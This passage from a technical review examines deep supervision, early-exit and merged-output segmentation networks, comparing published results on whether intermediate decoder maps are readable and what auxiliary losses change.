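The 12-section difference may be a real gain or luck. The paper does not report how often the networks with and without deep supervision disagreed, but if they gave different answers on more than about 37 sections, a gap of 12 would be within the range that chance produces at the usual 5% level. Sections from the same slide also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes chance differences larger. The paper reports only one trained network of each kind, so readers can't tell how much the result would vary with retraining.

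The validation results don't support a gain either. The network with deep supervision was 0.001 ahead of the plain one in accuracy and 0.001 behind it on the score that Le’Clerc Arrastia and colleagues used to select models. Their preprint reports 74 errors for the deeply supervised network and the published version reports 71, so the count for the same experiment changed by a quarter of the supposed gain.

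*A fast and fully-automated deep-learning approach for accurate hemorrhage segmentation*, which measured bleeding in head CT scans, reports larger effects. Removing deep supervision lowered Dice by 0.05, precision by 0.04 and recall by 0.06. Deep supervision may well matter more when the score depends on every pixel. In the carcinoma study, though, it may have helped but does not seem to have been decisive.

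The first block's accuracy of 0.9612 is close to the final output's, whether or not the auxiliary losses improved that output. However, the results don't include a comparison with a probe on the plain network, which might have produced a usable map at the same depth without any extra training.

### Cutting UNet++ short

*UNet++* (Zhou, Siddiquee and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that engineers can cut down after training. It consists of four U-Nets of different depths that share an encoder. The shallowest, L1, halves the image's resolution once before restoring it, while the deepest, L4, halves it four times. Each U-Net has its own head, and all four losses have equal weight. L3 uses nothing that only L4 computes, so an engineer can delete L4's extra layers and take the segmentation from L3's head.

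Early outputs in this network have different weaknesses from the first map in the carcinoma network. That map comes after the whole encoder, so it uses information from a wide area of tissue but has only 32×32 cells. L1's output has full resolution, but each pixel's label depends on a small neighbourhood. One would expect the carcinoma map to detect a tumour but outline it poorly, and L1 to follow edges well but sometimes mislabel the regions inside them.

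Cutting the network back to L3 reduced inference time by 32.2% and memory by 75.6%, and lowered IoU by only 0.6 points on average. Cutting further saved more time, but Zhou and colleagues report that it reduced accuracy significantly. They recommend checking each level on validation data, because an engineer can't know in advance how far to cut.

The best U-Net depth varies with the images. Before the combined network was built, plain U-Nets of each depth were trained separately on three sets of images. The table gives their IoU in per cent.

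| Depth | Parameters | Nerve tissue, electron microscope | Cells | Brain tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 million | 86.8 | 88.6 | 86.9 |
| L2 | 0.5 million | 87.6 | 89.4 | 88.7 |
| L3 | 1.9 million | 88.2 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| L4 | 7.8 million | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.2 |

On the cell and brain tumour datasets, the third level (L3) scored higher than the fourth (L4), so adding the deepest layers reduced accuracy. On the nerve tissue dataset, every extra level helped, but the fourth added only 0.14 points. L1 has about an eightieth of L4's parameters, yet it came within 2.4 points of L4 on all three datasets.

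Zhou and colleagues compared shallow networks trained alone with the same networks trained as part of UNet++ and then cut out. On liver scans, the shallowest network, L1, scored 5 points higher when it had trained inside UNet++. During joint training, gradients from the deeper networks' losses also reach L1's layers, and they seem to have improved those layers in a way that L1's own loss did not. Part of an early output's accuracy can therefore come from training with later layers that it doesn't use to produce its map.

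Zhou and colleagues also repeated their experiments 20 times, so their estimate of what deep supervision adds to the final result is steadier than the carcinoma study's. Across six kinds of images, deep supervision changed the full network's IoU by between −0.07 and +0.81 points. The supervised version averages its four outputs, so some of the gain may come from the averaging.

### Networks that stop when the map looks good enough

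An early-exit network has heads at several depths and, for each image, stops at the first output that passes some check. Early-exit segmentation goes back at least to *Multi-Exit Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2021), which searched for the number and placement of exits that would keep the loss of accuracy within a percentage point. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) describes several successors. These networks are designed to save computation, but because they can return early maps as final results, researchers have a reason to measure how accurate those maps are.

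Accuracy depends heavily on where the exits are. In *Early-Exit Criteria for Edge Semantic Segmentation*, Gilbert, Pacheco and colleagues put seven exits at roughly equal intervals of computation along DeepLabV3, a network without a U-shaped decoder, and tested it on photographs of 20 kinds of object. The mean IoU of the successive exits was 0.33, 0.38, 0.48, 0.59, 0.68, 0.69 and 0.70, and the final output reached 0.71. Each exit used a slimmed-down copy of DeepLabV3's multi-layer classifier, so the early heads were not especially weak.

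The DeepLabV3 results make the good early map in the carcinoma network less surprising. A quarter of the way through DeepLabV3, the map was barely half as good as the final one, and it came close only after about five eighths of the computation. The first decoder block in the carcinoma network comes well after that point, when the whole encoder has already run. The two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, though (20 classes scored pixel by pixel against a single yes-or-no label).

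In *Early Exiting U-Net for Efficient Processing on UAVs*, Boni, Moursi and colleagues (2026) placed one early exit just before the bottleneck of a very small U-Net. The network estimates the thickness of oil spills from drone radar, in 11 classes from 0 to 10 mm. They trained both outputs together using deep supervision with equal weights, averaging the two losses. On 51 simulated test scenes, mean IoU was 0.761 at the early exit and 0.787 at the final output.

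The early maps had rougher borders between thicknesses and more stray pixels than the full network's maps, especially when there was oil near the edge of the image. They also distinguished 1 mm of oil from clean water less accurately, but 5 mm of oil from neighbouring thicknesses more accurately. The average IoU doesn't show that the extra layers improved some classes at the expense of others.

Boni and colleagues decide when to stop by averaging each pixel's highest class probability over the image. A small uncertain region barely affects this average. In a 100×100 image, for example, the network might give 0.99 to its chosen class at 9,900 pixels and only 0.5 at the other 100, which make up the whole of a small slick. The average would be 0.985, enough to pass a threshold of 0.981, which was so strict that none of their test images exited early.

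Images that fail the check for stopping early must also go through the remaining layers, which reduces the average saving. The early path takes 151 million multiplications and the full path takes 336 million, while the original network, which has no early exit, takes 261 million. In the 8-bit version with a threshold of 0.945, 73% of the images left early, and the average saving was 23% compared with the original network. Mean IoU fell from 0.790 to 0.770.

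*EA-LiteUNet* (Wang, Ruhaiyem and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin-lesion network with exits in the decoder, which makes it the closest to the carcinoma design. The network stops once the map's average uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise it computes a second score, meant to reflect how difficult the lesion's boundary is, and continues only if that score is high. The table shows the effect of removing each check, with boundary errors given for images 256 pixels wide.

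| Version | Dice | Boundary error | Computation (billion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 92.08% | 12.89 pixels | 0.62 |
| Without the confidence exit | 92.15% | 12.56 pixels | 1.02 |
| Without the boundary check | 91.68% | 14.87 pixels | 0.55 |

The confidence exit saved 39% of the computation and barely affected Dice or boundary error. Removing the boundary check also barely changed Dice, but it raised the boundary error by 15%. Skin lesions in these photographs are mostly single large patches, and a map taken too early still covers nearly all of the patch but gets its outline wrong. Dice is therefore a poor measure of whether an early map is good enough when the outline matters.

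The explanation of how the boundary check works is less convincing than the result. Part of the boundary score is the average lesion probability in a narrow band around the predicted outline. A sharp outline has values near 1 on one side and near 0 on the other, so its average is about 0.5, the same as for a blurred outline. As defined in the paper, this average is therefore barely useful for distinguishing the two, and the benefit presumably comes from the other parts of the score. Wang, Ruhaiyem and colleagues also report results only for the whole system, in which easy images exit early and hard ones continue through the network, so their figures don't show how good the first map would be on a difficult lesion.

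### Which objects an early map gets right

An early decoder map is usually good enough to show whether an object is present and roughly where it is, provided the object is many grid cells wide in every direction. It tends to fail on objects only a cell or two wide and on tasks that need an accurate border. It may also fail to separate classes that look nearly alike, such as clean water and a millimetre of oil, though the 5 mm result shows that it doesn't always.

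Networks that vary the amount of computation across an image show the same pattern. Courdier, Teja and Fleuret (2022), in *PAUMER for Semantic Segmentation*, built one that stops processing a patch once an auxiliary decoder's prediction for it is confident. The patches that needed further processing were mostly on boundaries or showed smaller and rarer classes. Görmez and Koyuncu (2022), in *Class Based Thresholding in Early Exit Semantic Segmentation Networks*, found that setting a separate confidence threshold for each class let pixels of easy classes finish sooner without reducing mean IoU.

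Most images contain both easy and hard objects, which is a problem for any method that makes one decision for the whole image. In *A Deeper Look into the Limitations of Early-Exit Architectures*, Bałazy, McAuley and Tabor (2025) studied networks that list the objects in a picture and found that early exits helped when each picture had one label, but much less when it had several. Their example is a street scene in which the cars are obvious and a bicycle is not, so an exit late enough for the bicycle wastes computation on the cars. Some recent work still adapts computation image by image, including *Image-Specific Adaptation of Transformer Encoders for Compute-Efficient Segmentation* (Yao, Aich and colleagues, 2026). A tissue section with one large tumour nest and a few tiny ones poses the same problem, and detecting the large nest alone is enough to label the section correctly.

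The usual scores are also least informative about small objects. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) compared several architectures with nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system. One matched nnU-Net's Dice score and had a smaller boundary error, but detected no more of the small lesions. Missing a 20-pixel lesion hardly changes the Dice score of a scan that also contains a 5,000-pixel lesion. A comparison of early and final maps should therefore count the lesions detected in each as well as measure overlap.

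In that study, changing the architecture never recovered the missed lesions. Networks trained with a loss that gives individual lesions more weight found 9 to 16 percentage points more of the small ones than the alternative architectures trained with the ordinary loss. This suggests that some of what early maps miss is due to training rather than depth. Majority targets, for instance, penalise an early head for marking a small lesion that the block's features may well encode.

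## What do intermediate maps show when only their combination is trained?

Some networks put heads on their decoder blocks, add the resulting score maps together, and compare only the sum with the correct segmentation during training. The sum can be accurate even if none of the individual maps looks like a segmentation.

Papers use the term "deep supervision" for different designs. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiomics Survival Prediction* (2018) uses it for a network that sums the outputs of segmentation layers at several decoder levels to form its final output. Other papers use it for a separate loss on each map. Anyone interpreting the maps therefore has to check which outputs enter the loss.

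### How a merged output works

Kayalıbay, Jensen and van der Smagt (2017), in *CNN-based Segmentation of Medical Imaging Data*, describe a simple merged output for MRI volumes. Their network produces score maps at a quarter, half and all of the input's size in each dimension. It enlarges the smallest map and adds it to the middle one, then enlarges that sum and adds it to the full-size map. Le’Clerc Arrastia and colleagues also tried a merged output, in which each map has a learned weight. In general,

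$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\, \Gamma_b(s_b)\right)$$

where $s_b$ is the score map of block $b$, $\Gamma_b$ enlarges it to full size, and $w_b$ is its weight. In the MRI network, every weight is 1.

Kayalıbay and colleagues wanted the merge to speed up training by "encouraging" earlier layers to produce good segmentations. They compared networks with and without it on 30 hand scans, using six-fold cross-validation. Both versions reached a similar validation loss, but the one with the merge converged much faster and had better Dice scores on the test scans.

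The faster convergence makes sense, because each head gives the gradient a short route into its block, just as an auxiliary loss does. But the gradient carries a different correction. For two classes, let $s_b$ be the tumour score minus the normal score at one pixel. With cross-entropy, the gradients are

$$\text{own loss: } p_b - y \qquad\qquad \text{merged loss: } w_b\,(p - y)$$

where $p_b$ is the probability from the block's own map and $p$ is the probability from the sum. Once the sum is right at a pixel, the merged loss hardly corrects any of the maps there, however wrong they are. The merge therefore helps the gradient reach early blocks without requiring those blocks to produce a segmentation.

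### Two wrong maps with a correct sum

Suppose a network has to find the pancreas in a scan, and four of the pixels lie in the pancreas, the liver, a kidney and the surrounding fat. The numbers below are invented scores for pancreas minus scores for everything else, so a positive number means "pancreas". Both maps have a weight of 1 in the combination.

| | Pancreas | Liver | Kidney | Fat | Dice for the pancreas |
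|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | −2 | −7 | −7 | +1 | 0 |
| Map B | +5 | +5 | +5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Sum | +3 | −2 | −2 | −3 | 1 |

Map A shows dark organs on a brighter background, and map B marks every organ. At the liver and the kidney, the −7s in map A outweigh the +5s in map B, so the sum is negative there. The sum stays positive at the pancreas because map A darkens it only a little.

The average cross-entropy of the sum is 0.09. Scored separately, map A has a loss of 0.86 and map B 2.51, both worse than the 0.69 of a blank map that gives every pixel a probability of 0.5. At the liver pixel, map B gives a 99% probability of pancreas. A loss on map B alone would lower that score with a gradient of 0.99, but the merged loss has a gradient of only 0.12.

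Many different pairs of maps have the same sum. One map could be blank and the other could be the finished segmentation. In a real decoder, any coarse pattern can move from an early map to a later one without changing the output, as long as the later map has the resolution to represent it. The merged loss is the same for all these divisions, so how the output is divided between the maps depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the course of training.

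### An inverted map in a pancreas network

Turečková, Tureček and colleagues (2020) report a very similar pattern in *Improving CT Image Tumor Segmentation Through Deep Supervision and Attentional Gates*. They used the summed design from Kayalıbay and colleagues in V-Net, a three-dimensional relative of U-Net, to segment the pancreas and its tumours in CT scans. They computed the loss, a combination of Dice and cross-entropy, on the network's softmax output.

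The displayed score maps come from three levels of the network for one randomly chosen patient. Each map has channels for background, pancreas and tumour. The full-size map closely matched the final output, while the two coarser maps were noisier. In the pancreas channel, the second-level map looked inverted, with the pancreas in a dark area, and the third-level map highlighted all the organs in the image. Adding these two maps highlighted the pancreas.

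Training never required the second-level or third-level map to segment the pancreas on its own. We therefore can't conclude from the third-level map that the network finds all the organs first and then selects the pancreas, or from the second-level map that it rejected the pancreas.

Even the apparent inversion is uncertain, because softmax compares all three channels, so viewing one alone can be misleading. A pancreas pixel with scores of −2 for pancreas, −5 for background and −6 for tumour looks dark in the pancreas channel, yet softmax gives pancreas a probability of 0.94. Turečková and colleagues describe the channels separately and don't report what each map would predict with all three channels combined.

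They conclude that all the coarser maps have "a relevant impact on the final result", but displaying the maps can't establish this. The full-size map already resembled the final output, so the coarser ones may have added little. Removing one map from the sum and measuring the change in accuracy would test this, as would comparing the sizes of the scores in each map. The network was reasonably accurate, with a mean Dice of 79.6% for the pancreas and 52.6% for its tumours in five-fold cross-validation, so the odd-looking maps don't seem to come from failed training. However, the maps shown come from a single patient, and those from other scans may look different.

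### Do networks learn maps that cancel?

There is stronger evidence of cancelling outputs from ensembles, groups of networks that make a joint prediction. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared ensembles whose members had separate losses with ensembles trained only on their combined prediction. They write the combined loss as

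$$\text{combined loss} = \text{average individual loss} - \text{disagreement}$$

When an ensemble averages its members' scores, their disagreement measures how far each member's probabilities are from the ensemble's. Training can reduce the combined loss by making the members more accurate or by making them disagree more. Members can disagree trivially by shifting their outputs in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel. Jeffares and colleagues call this "learner collusion", though it requires only a shared loss, not communication between the networks.

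On four tabular datasets, subtracting each member's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged, typically removed around half of the disagreement in jointly trained ensembles. Removing some members at test time also increased the error of these ensembles much more than that of ensembles trained mostly on individual losses. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an ensemble of five small networks reached 68.1% accuracy when the networks were trained separately and 62.7% when they were trained jointly.

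Unlike the members of an ensemble, a decoder's blocks work at different resolutions, and each builds on the features of the one before, so dividing the work between them may be useful. Results from Kayalıbay and colleagues also suggest that merging can help a decoder, whereas joint training made the ensembles worse. The ensemble experiments show that ordinary training can produce outputs that cancel each other, but not how often this happens in decoders.

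### The carcinoma network with a merged output

Le’Clerc Arrastia and colleagues compared the two ways of training. In the second arm of the carcinoma study, they removed the losses on the five separate maps and trained only a weighted sum of the maps, using the same encoder, decoder and training slides.

The merged network's first map marks the tumour's approximate location but covers an area "much larger than the final result", and later blocks add detail. In the directly supervised network, the first map already has about the right extent. An oversized first map does not increase the merged network's loss if later maps subtract the excess, whereas an auxiliary loss would penalise every coarse cell that the map wrongly marked.

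The two networks' final results were close. On the test sections, the merged network made about 81 errors, against 71 for the directly supervised one. It missed more tumours, about 56 against 41, but raised fewer false alarms, about 25 against 30. On the validation sections, its accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.996 against 0.994. The first maps therefore differed clearly even though the networks had nearly the same layers and similar accuracy.

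The description of those maps is based on a few displayed patches. The team scored every map from the directly supervised network on the section test but did not do the same for the merged network, so we don't know how much worse its first map would have scored. They suggest merging may be more useful when the aim is an exact border, but report no border measurements for either network.

### What the learned weights mean

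The learned weights, from the first block to the last, are 0.1590, −0.1645, 0.1603, −0.2963 and 0.0036. Their magnitudes don't rank the blocks by importance, so they don't show that the fourth block is the most important or that the last is almost irrelevant.

A negative weight reverses a map's meaning. The example below compares two pixels, one inside a tumour and one just outside it, using the real weights and invented scores. For simplicity, only blocks 1 and 4 have non-zero scores.

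| | Block 1 score | Block 4 score | Weighted sum | Tumour probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the tumour | +8 | −5 | 1.27 + 1.48 = 2.75 | 0.94 |
| Just outside | +8 | +10 | 1.27 − 2.96 = −1.69 | 0.16 |

Block 1 marks both pixels, like the oversized first map in the study. Block 4 corrects block 1's error, but its map is dark inside the tumour and bright outside. A reader who didn't know the sign of block 4's weight would think the block had mistaken the background for the tumour.

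The sign is also partly arbitrary. Flipping the sign of every number in a head and of its weight would leave the final output unchanged. The paper doesn't give the starting weights, but the team used PyTorch, which by default starts a linear layer with five inputs at random weights between about −0.45 and 0.45. All five learned weights lie in that range. A block that started with a negative weight may have learned an inverted map to suit it.

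According to the caption, the team applied softmax to the merged network's maps for display, but the paper doesn't say whether they multiplied the maps by their weights first. Bright areas in the second and fourth maps, which have negative weights, are evidence for tumour if they did and against it if they didn't. The finding that the first map's tumour area is too large holds either way, because its weight is positive and multiplying by it doesn't change where the tumour probability exceeds 0.5.

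Applying softmax to the raw scores would also make the maps look too confident. In the example above, block 1's score of 8 would appear as a tumour probability of 0.9997. After weighting, that score adds only 1.27 to the sum, which alone would give a probability of 0.78.

The size of a weight is no easier to interpret, because each score is multiplied by its weight before being summed. A score of 10 with the first block's weight adds 1.59, as does a score of 442 with the last block's weight. Scores that large may be unlikely, but the architecture allows them. The carcinoma network normalises the outputs of its other convolutions but not those of its heads, so the heads' scores can differ in scale. The paper doesn't report how large they are. A better measure of a block's contribution would be how much its weighted scores vary across the image, because even a large constant offset doesn't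 distinguish one pixel from another.

In *Dynamic Feature Fusion for Semantic Edge Detection*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined CASENet, a network that detects object edges and labels them by object class. CASENet combines three fine maps with one coarse, top-level map. The top-level map had the largest weight for every class and much stronger responses than the other maps. When Hu and colleagues scored it separately, it did almost as well as the combined output. This result is much better evidence than the weights alone that the fine maps contributed little.

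Their own network brings the maps to a similar scale before combining them and sets the weights separately for each pixel, so no single number describes a map's contribution to the whole image. On street scenes, its best version raised the mean F-score, a measure of edge accuracy, from 78.4% to 80.4%.

### Edge detection with and without a loss on each map

*Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* (Xie and Tu, 2015) has the clearest test of how separate losses affect a set of maps. It compares the same network trained with and without a loss on each map, keeping the loss on the weighted sum in both cases.

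Xie and Tu's network uses the convolutional part of VGG-16, an image classifier, and has no decoder. A head attached to the last convolution in each of its five stages produces what they call a side output. The first side output comes from a full-resolution grid on which each position depends on a patch 5 pixels wide. The fifth comes from a grid reduced sixteenfold, with patches 196 pixels wide. The maps therefore become coarser with depth, whereas a decoder's become finer, and the first appears after only two convolutions, not after a whole encoder.

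The network enlarges all five score maps to full size and combines them with learned weights that start at 1/5 each. Xie and Tu trained one version to minimise only the loss on this weighted sum. They trained another with an additional loss on each map, and weighted the five map losses equally. They used the Berkeley dataset of natural images, with 200 images for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. Several people had traced the edges in each image, and a pixel counted as an edge in training only if at least three of them had marked it.

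With the separate losses, the maps progressed from fine local edges to coarse object outlines, and the important boundaries remained visible. Without those losses, Xie and Tu write, the maps lacked "discernible order", and many important edges were missing from the deeper maps. They illustrate this with two images.

Xie and Tu report two measures for the combined output. The F-score combines the share of marked edges that are correct with the share of true edges found, using the best single cut-off for the whole test set. Average precision summarises performance over all cut-offs. They later retrained both versions on full-resolution images, plus copies scaled to 0.5 and 1.5 times the original size.

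| Training run | Measure | Loss on the sum only | Loss on the sum and on each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | F-score | .771 | .782 |
| Original | Average precision | .738 | .787 |
| Retrained | F-score | .785 | .790 |
| Retrained | Average precision | .730 | .811 |

The gap in F-score shrank from .011 to .005 after retraining, while the gap in average precision grew from .049 to .081. The network without separate losses was nearly as good at its best cut-off, but its edge probabilities were less useful across the full range of cut-offs. Xie and Tu think that this network had become heavily biased towards the edges of large structures. The separate losses improved the final output here, but the F-score alone hardly shows how different the intermediate maps were.

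Another experiment suggests the F-score is even less informative about the maps. In the journal version of the paper, Xie and Tu trained five independent networks, with between 2 and 13 convolutional layers, and averaged their outputs. The F-score was .784, almost the same as the .785 of the single network trained only on its sum, although each independent network had learned to produce an edge map by itself.

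Xie and Tu also scored the individual maps of the version with separate losses, but part of that table is unreliable. The rows for the second and third maps match those for two different networks in another table, FCN-8S and FCN-2S, on all three reported measures. The second map and FCN-8S both have an F-score of .697, and the third map and FCN-2S both have .738. The journal manuscript repeats these numbers. Six matching figures are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and we can't tell from the paper which rows are right.

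The other three maps have F-scores of .595, .740 and .606, against .782 for the weighted sum. The fifth map is weak alone, but adding it to a plain average of the first four raised the F-score from .760 to .774. Xie and Tu don't report scores for each map from the network trained only on its sum, so their evidence that those maps are disordered is visual. The carcinoma study and the pancreas example also suggest this disorder.

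### Training each map as well as the sum

These experiments suggest that intermediate maps are readable because each one has its own loss. Heads, short gradient paths and an accurate final output aren't enough to make them readable. A network can also be trained with a loss on each map and another on the merged output, as Xie and Tu did, so merging the maps doesn't require giving up their readability.

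Some recent networks compute a training loss on every combination of their maps. *SA²Net* (2025), which segments the spine in ultrasound images, has two maps and computes a loss on each of them and on their combination. *An Efficient Dual-Line Decoder Network with Multi-Scale Convolutional Attention for Multi-organ Segmentation* (2025) does the same with four maps from two decoders. For each of the 15 non-empty subsets of these maps, training adds up the maps' scores and compares the result with the correct segmentation, then sums the 15 losses. Four of the subsets contain only one map, so each map has to work as a segmentation by itself.

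The pancreas example shows how strongly this changes what training favours. Maps A and B have losses of 0.86 and 2.51, and their sum has a loss of 0.09, for a total of 3.46. Replacing both with a map that has half the correct sum at every pixel (+1.5 for the pancreas, −1 for the liver and kidney, and −1.5 for the fat) leaves the final output identical but lowers the total to 0.60, because each map now has a loss of only 0.26. The merged loss alone would be the same for both pairs.

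Jeffares and colleagues gradually shifted the training of their ensembles from individual losses to the combined one, and the cancelling outputs typically appeared only when nearly all of the weight was on the combined loss. If decoders behave the same way, a small separate loss on each map would prevent most of the cancelling, though a very small one might still leave the early maps rough.

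## Does deep supervision reveal where the network decides, or change it?

When an early decoder block produces a readable segmentation map, its features might have contained the segmentation even without deep supervision, in which case the auxiliary head only displays it. Alternatively, the auxiliary loss may have moved the segmentation to that block by training layers near the bottleneck to perform computations that later blocks would otherwise have performed.

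If the deep supervision loss changes where in the decoder the segmentation forms, an early map from an auxiliary head describes only networks trained with that loss. Otherwise, the map shows something about how networks of that design segment images in general.

### Three ways to read a map from a block

An auxiliary head trains with the network and a probe trains on a frozen one, but both learn to predict the correct labels. Like a probe, a lens leaves the network frozen, but its target is the network's own final output.

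Lenses come from work on language models, which predict the next word. As Saurez, Lee and Har explain in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), the logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to its intermediate features. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first adjusts those features with a separate small linear layer for each depth.

| Readout | What training adjusts | Target | What a good map shows |
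|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary head | the head and the network | correct labels | a network trained this way has a readable segmentation at that block |
| Probe | only the probe | correct labels | the correct segmentation is readable from features that had no loss of their own |
| Lens | only the lens | the network's final output | the features already predict the output, whether it is right or wrong |

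Suppose the carcinoma network wrongly gives a hair follicle a tumour probability of 0.9. Cross-entropy against the correct label is 2.30 for a readout that also gives 0.9, and 0.11 for one that gives 0.1. A lens instead minimises its divergence from the network's output,

$$\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the network's final probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ is the lens's probability. This is 0 for a lens that gives 0.9 and 1.76 for one that gives 0.1. Training therefore pushes a probe to correct the network's mistake and a lens to reproduce it.

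If an auxiliary head marks the follicle as normal and the final output marks it as tumour, the head and the later blocks may simply weigh the same features differently, so the disagreement doesn't show that the network had the right answer and then lost it. A lens is better for finding the block at which the mistake becomes predictable.

Wherever the final output is correct, a lens and a probe have almost the same target, so their maps should look alike on most pixels. *Multi-Exit Semantic Segmentation Networks* gives a rough idea of how alike. It compared heads trained towards the labels with heads trained towards the final output, on two networks and at three depths in each. The two kinds of head differed by at most 0.52 points in mean IoU against the correct labels. These scores don't show how well either kind reproduces the network's errors, where a lens should differ most from a probe.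 To see that difference, a researcher would have to compare their maps on pixels the network gets wrong, preferably in images it didn't train on.

A lens for a decoder also needs more adapting than one for a language model. All layers of a typical language model have features of the same size, so the output layer can be applied to any of them. In a decoder, the grid and the number of channels change from block to block, so each block needs its own trained layer. The first block's grid is too coarse for even a perfect lens to reproduce the final borders, so a fair test would compare its map with the final output reduced to the same resolution.

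### The comparison that would decide it

To choose between the two explanations, researchers would train the same architecture several times with deep supervision and several times without it. They would then freeze every network and train identical 1×1 probes on every decoder block, against the same coarse targets. The supervised networks need new probes too, because comparing their auxiliary heads with probes on the plain networks would confuse differences in the features with differences in how the readouts were trained.

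Suppose probes on the first block reach a Dice of 0.85 in the networks trained with deep supervision. If they reach 0.84 in networks trained without it, the auxiliary head showed a segmentation that the network would have formed anyway. If they reach only 0.40, the auxiliary loss either moved the segmentation to this block or changed its form enough for a simple probe to read it.

An untrained network would be a useful control. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through layers with random weights. A good probe score therefore doesn't always mean that the network has learned anything, especially on an easy task.

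Similarity measures could compare plain and supervised networks more broadly. Alain and Bengio describe canonical correlation analysis, which Raghu and colleagues used in 2017. It finds the combinations of features in two networks that correlate most strongly, so it can compare networks whose individual neurons have taken on different roles. Two plain networks with different starting weights also differ somewhat, so the similarity between a plain and a supervised network should be compared with that baseline. The measure would show only how much the features changed, not whether the segmentation had moved to different layers.

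The carcinoma study doesn't include this comparison, although Le’Clerc Arrastia and colleagues trained the same network with and without auxiliary losses. They could have probed the network trained without these losses by fitting five 1×1 convolutions to its frozen features, which takes little work compared with training the network.

### Networks trained with and without early losses

*Multi-Exit Semantic Segmentation Networks* comes close to this comparison. It used DRN-50, a 50-layer segmentation network without a U-shaped decoder, on everyday photographs, with six exits at roughly equal intervals of computation. One version was trained only on its final output. The other used the final loss and one early loss at each training step, rotating through the early losses. The paper then froze both networks and trained early heads on them using the correct labels. The table gives mean IoU in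 per cent.

| Exit | Trained without early losses | Trained with early losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9 | 32.4 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 43.3 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 38.2 | 50.8 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 44.7 | 53.7 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 54.3 | 57.9 | 3.6 |
| Final output | 59.0 | 59.9 | 0.9 |

The standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.09 points, so chance can't explain the differences at the early exits. Deep supervision seems partly to reveal where the network decides and partly to change it. At exit 3, halfway through the computation, a map produced from the plain network already gets three quarters of the supervised network's score. The remaining quarter depends on the early losses.

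The comparison has two weaknesses. The supervised network's early heads may have started from partly trained weights, while the plain network had no early heads to start from. The framework also allows heads with up to three extra convolutional blocks, which can compute more than a 1×1 probe. Neither weakness seems likely to explain a 12-point gap.

These results are harder to apply to a U-Net because its skip connections let the output use features that bypass the bottleneck and the first decoder block. Ordinary training therefore puts less pressure on that block to hold the segmentation than it puts on exit 5 of DRN-50, where everything the output uses has to pass through. So although the gap shrinks towards the output, and a U-Net's first decoder block comes after the whole encoder, an auxiliary head on that block may do more than show what was already there.

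*How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison, also with three runs, on networks that label whole images. These networks stop at the first head whose confidence is high enough. The table gives accuracy in per cent when a network may use, on average, a quarter or all of the original network's computation.

| Network and images | Computation allowed | Heads added to a frozen plain network | Heads and network trained together | Plain training, then both together |
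|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 25% | 38.5 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 65.7 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| ViT-T, ImageNet | 25% | 10.2 | 36.4 | 35.9 |
| ViT-T, ImageNet | 100% | 71.6 | 68.4 | 71.2 |

Early losses again made the early features much more readable. Kubaty and colleagues also measured the rank of each layer's features, which is the number of independent directions along which they vary. In a plain network, the rank is higher in early layers than in late ones. Letting the early heads influence training raised the rank across the layers. The researchers also estimated that, with early heads, the early layers kept more information about the input image and the last layers kept less.

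So an early loss can have effects well beyond the layer it is attached to. But these classifiers distinguish up to 1,000 classes, so their heads use many feature directions. A two-class segmentation head uses only one, so it may disturb the other features much less.

In a test with a small classifier, Kubaty and colleagues matched up the neurons in pairs of networks and blended the networks' weights. The loss stayed low when they blended a plain network with one that had plain training first, which suggests that the two had reached similar solutions. It did not stay low when the second network had been trained jointly from the start. If the same holds for the larger networks in the table, a modest change to a plain network is enough to make its early features far more readable.

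### What probes find without deep supervision

When Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes, one of their main examples was ResNet-50, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes with a loss only at the end. They averaged each feature channel over the image before fitting the probes.

| Position in ResNet-50 | Probe error |
|---|---|
| Input image | 99% |
| After block 1 of 16 | 94% |
| After block 7 | 76% |
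| After block 13 | 51% |
| After block 14 | 41% |
| After block 16 | 31% |

The probes' error fell at almost every block, although nothing in the training required early layers to separate the classes. Alain and Bengio call this separation a "by-product" of the loss at the output. This supports the idea that some of what an auxiliary head displays would be present without the auxiliary loss. The classes become readable gradually, so the result does not identify a single depth at which the network decides. The probes also cannot show where in an image a layer could locate an object, because averaging over the image discards position.

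Their other large example, Inception v3, was trained with an auxiliary classifier on a side branch. Partway through training, that classifier had a slightly lower error than the main one. The probe readings from Inception v3 therefore can't show what the same layers would have looked like without the auxiliary classifier's loss.

A third experiment is more directly relevant to U-Nets. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, far too deep for its task, and added a skip connection around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers. Skip connections can also bypass a U-Net's early decoder blocks. On images where shallow features are nearly sufficient, those blocks might contribute little under ordinary training, and an auxiliary loss would then create a segmentation that they would not otherwise have produced. This is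 plausible because the shallowest U-Net in Zhou and colleagues' experiments did almost as well as the deepest.

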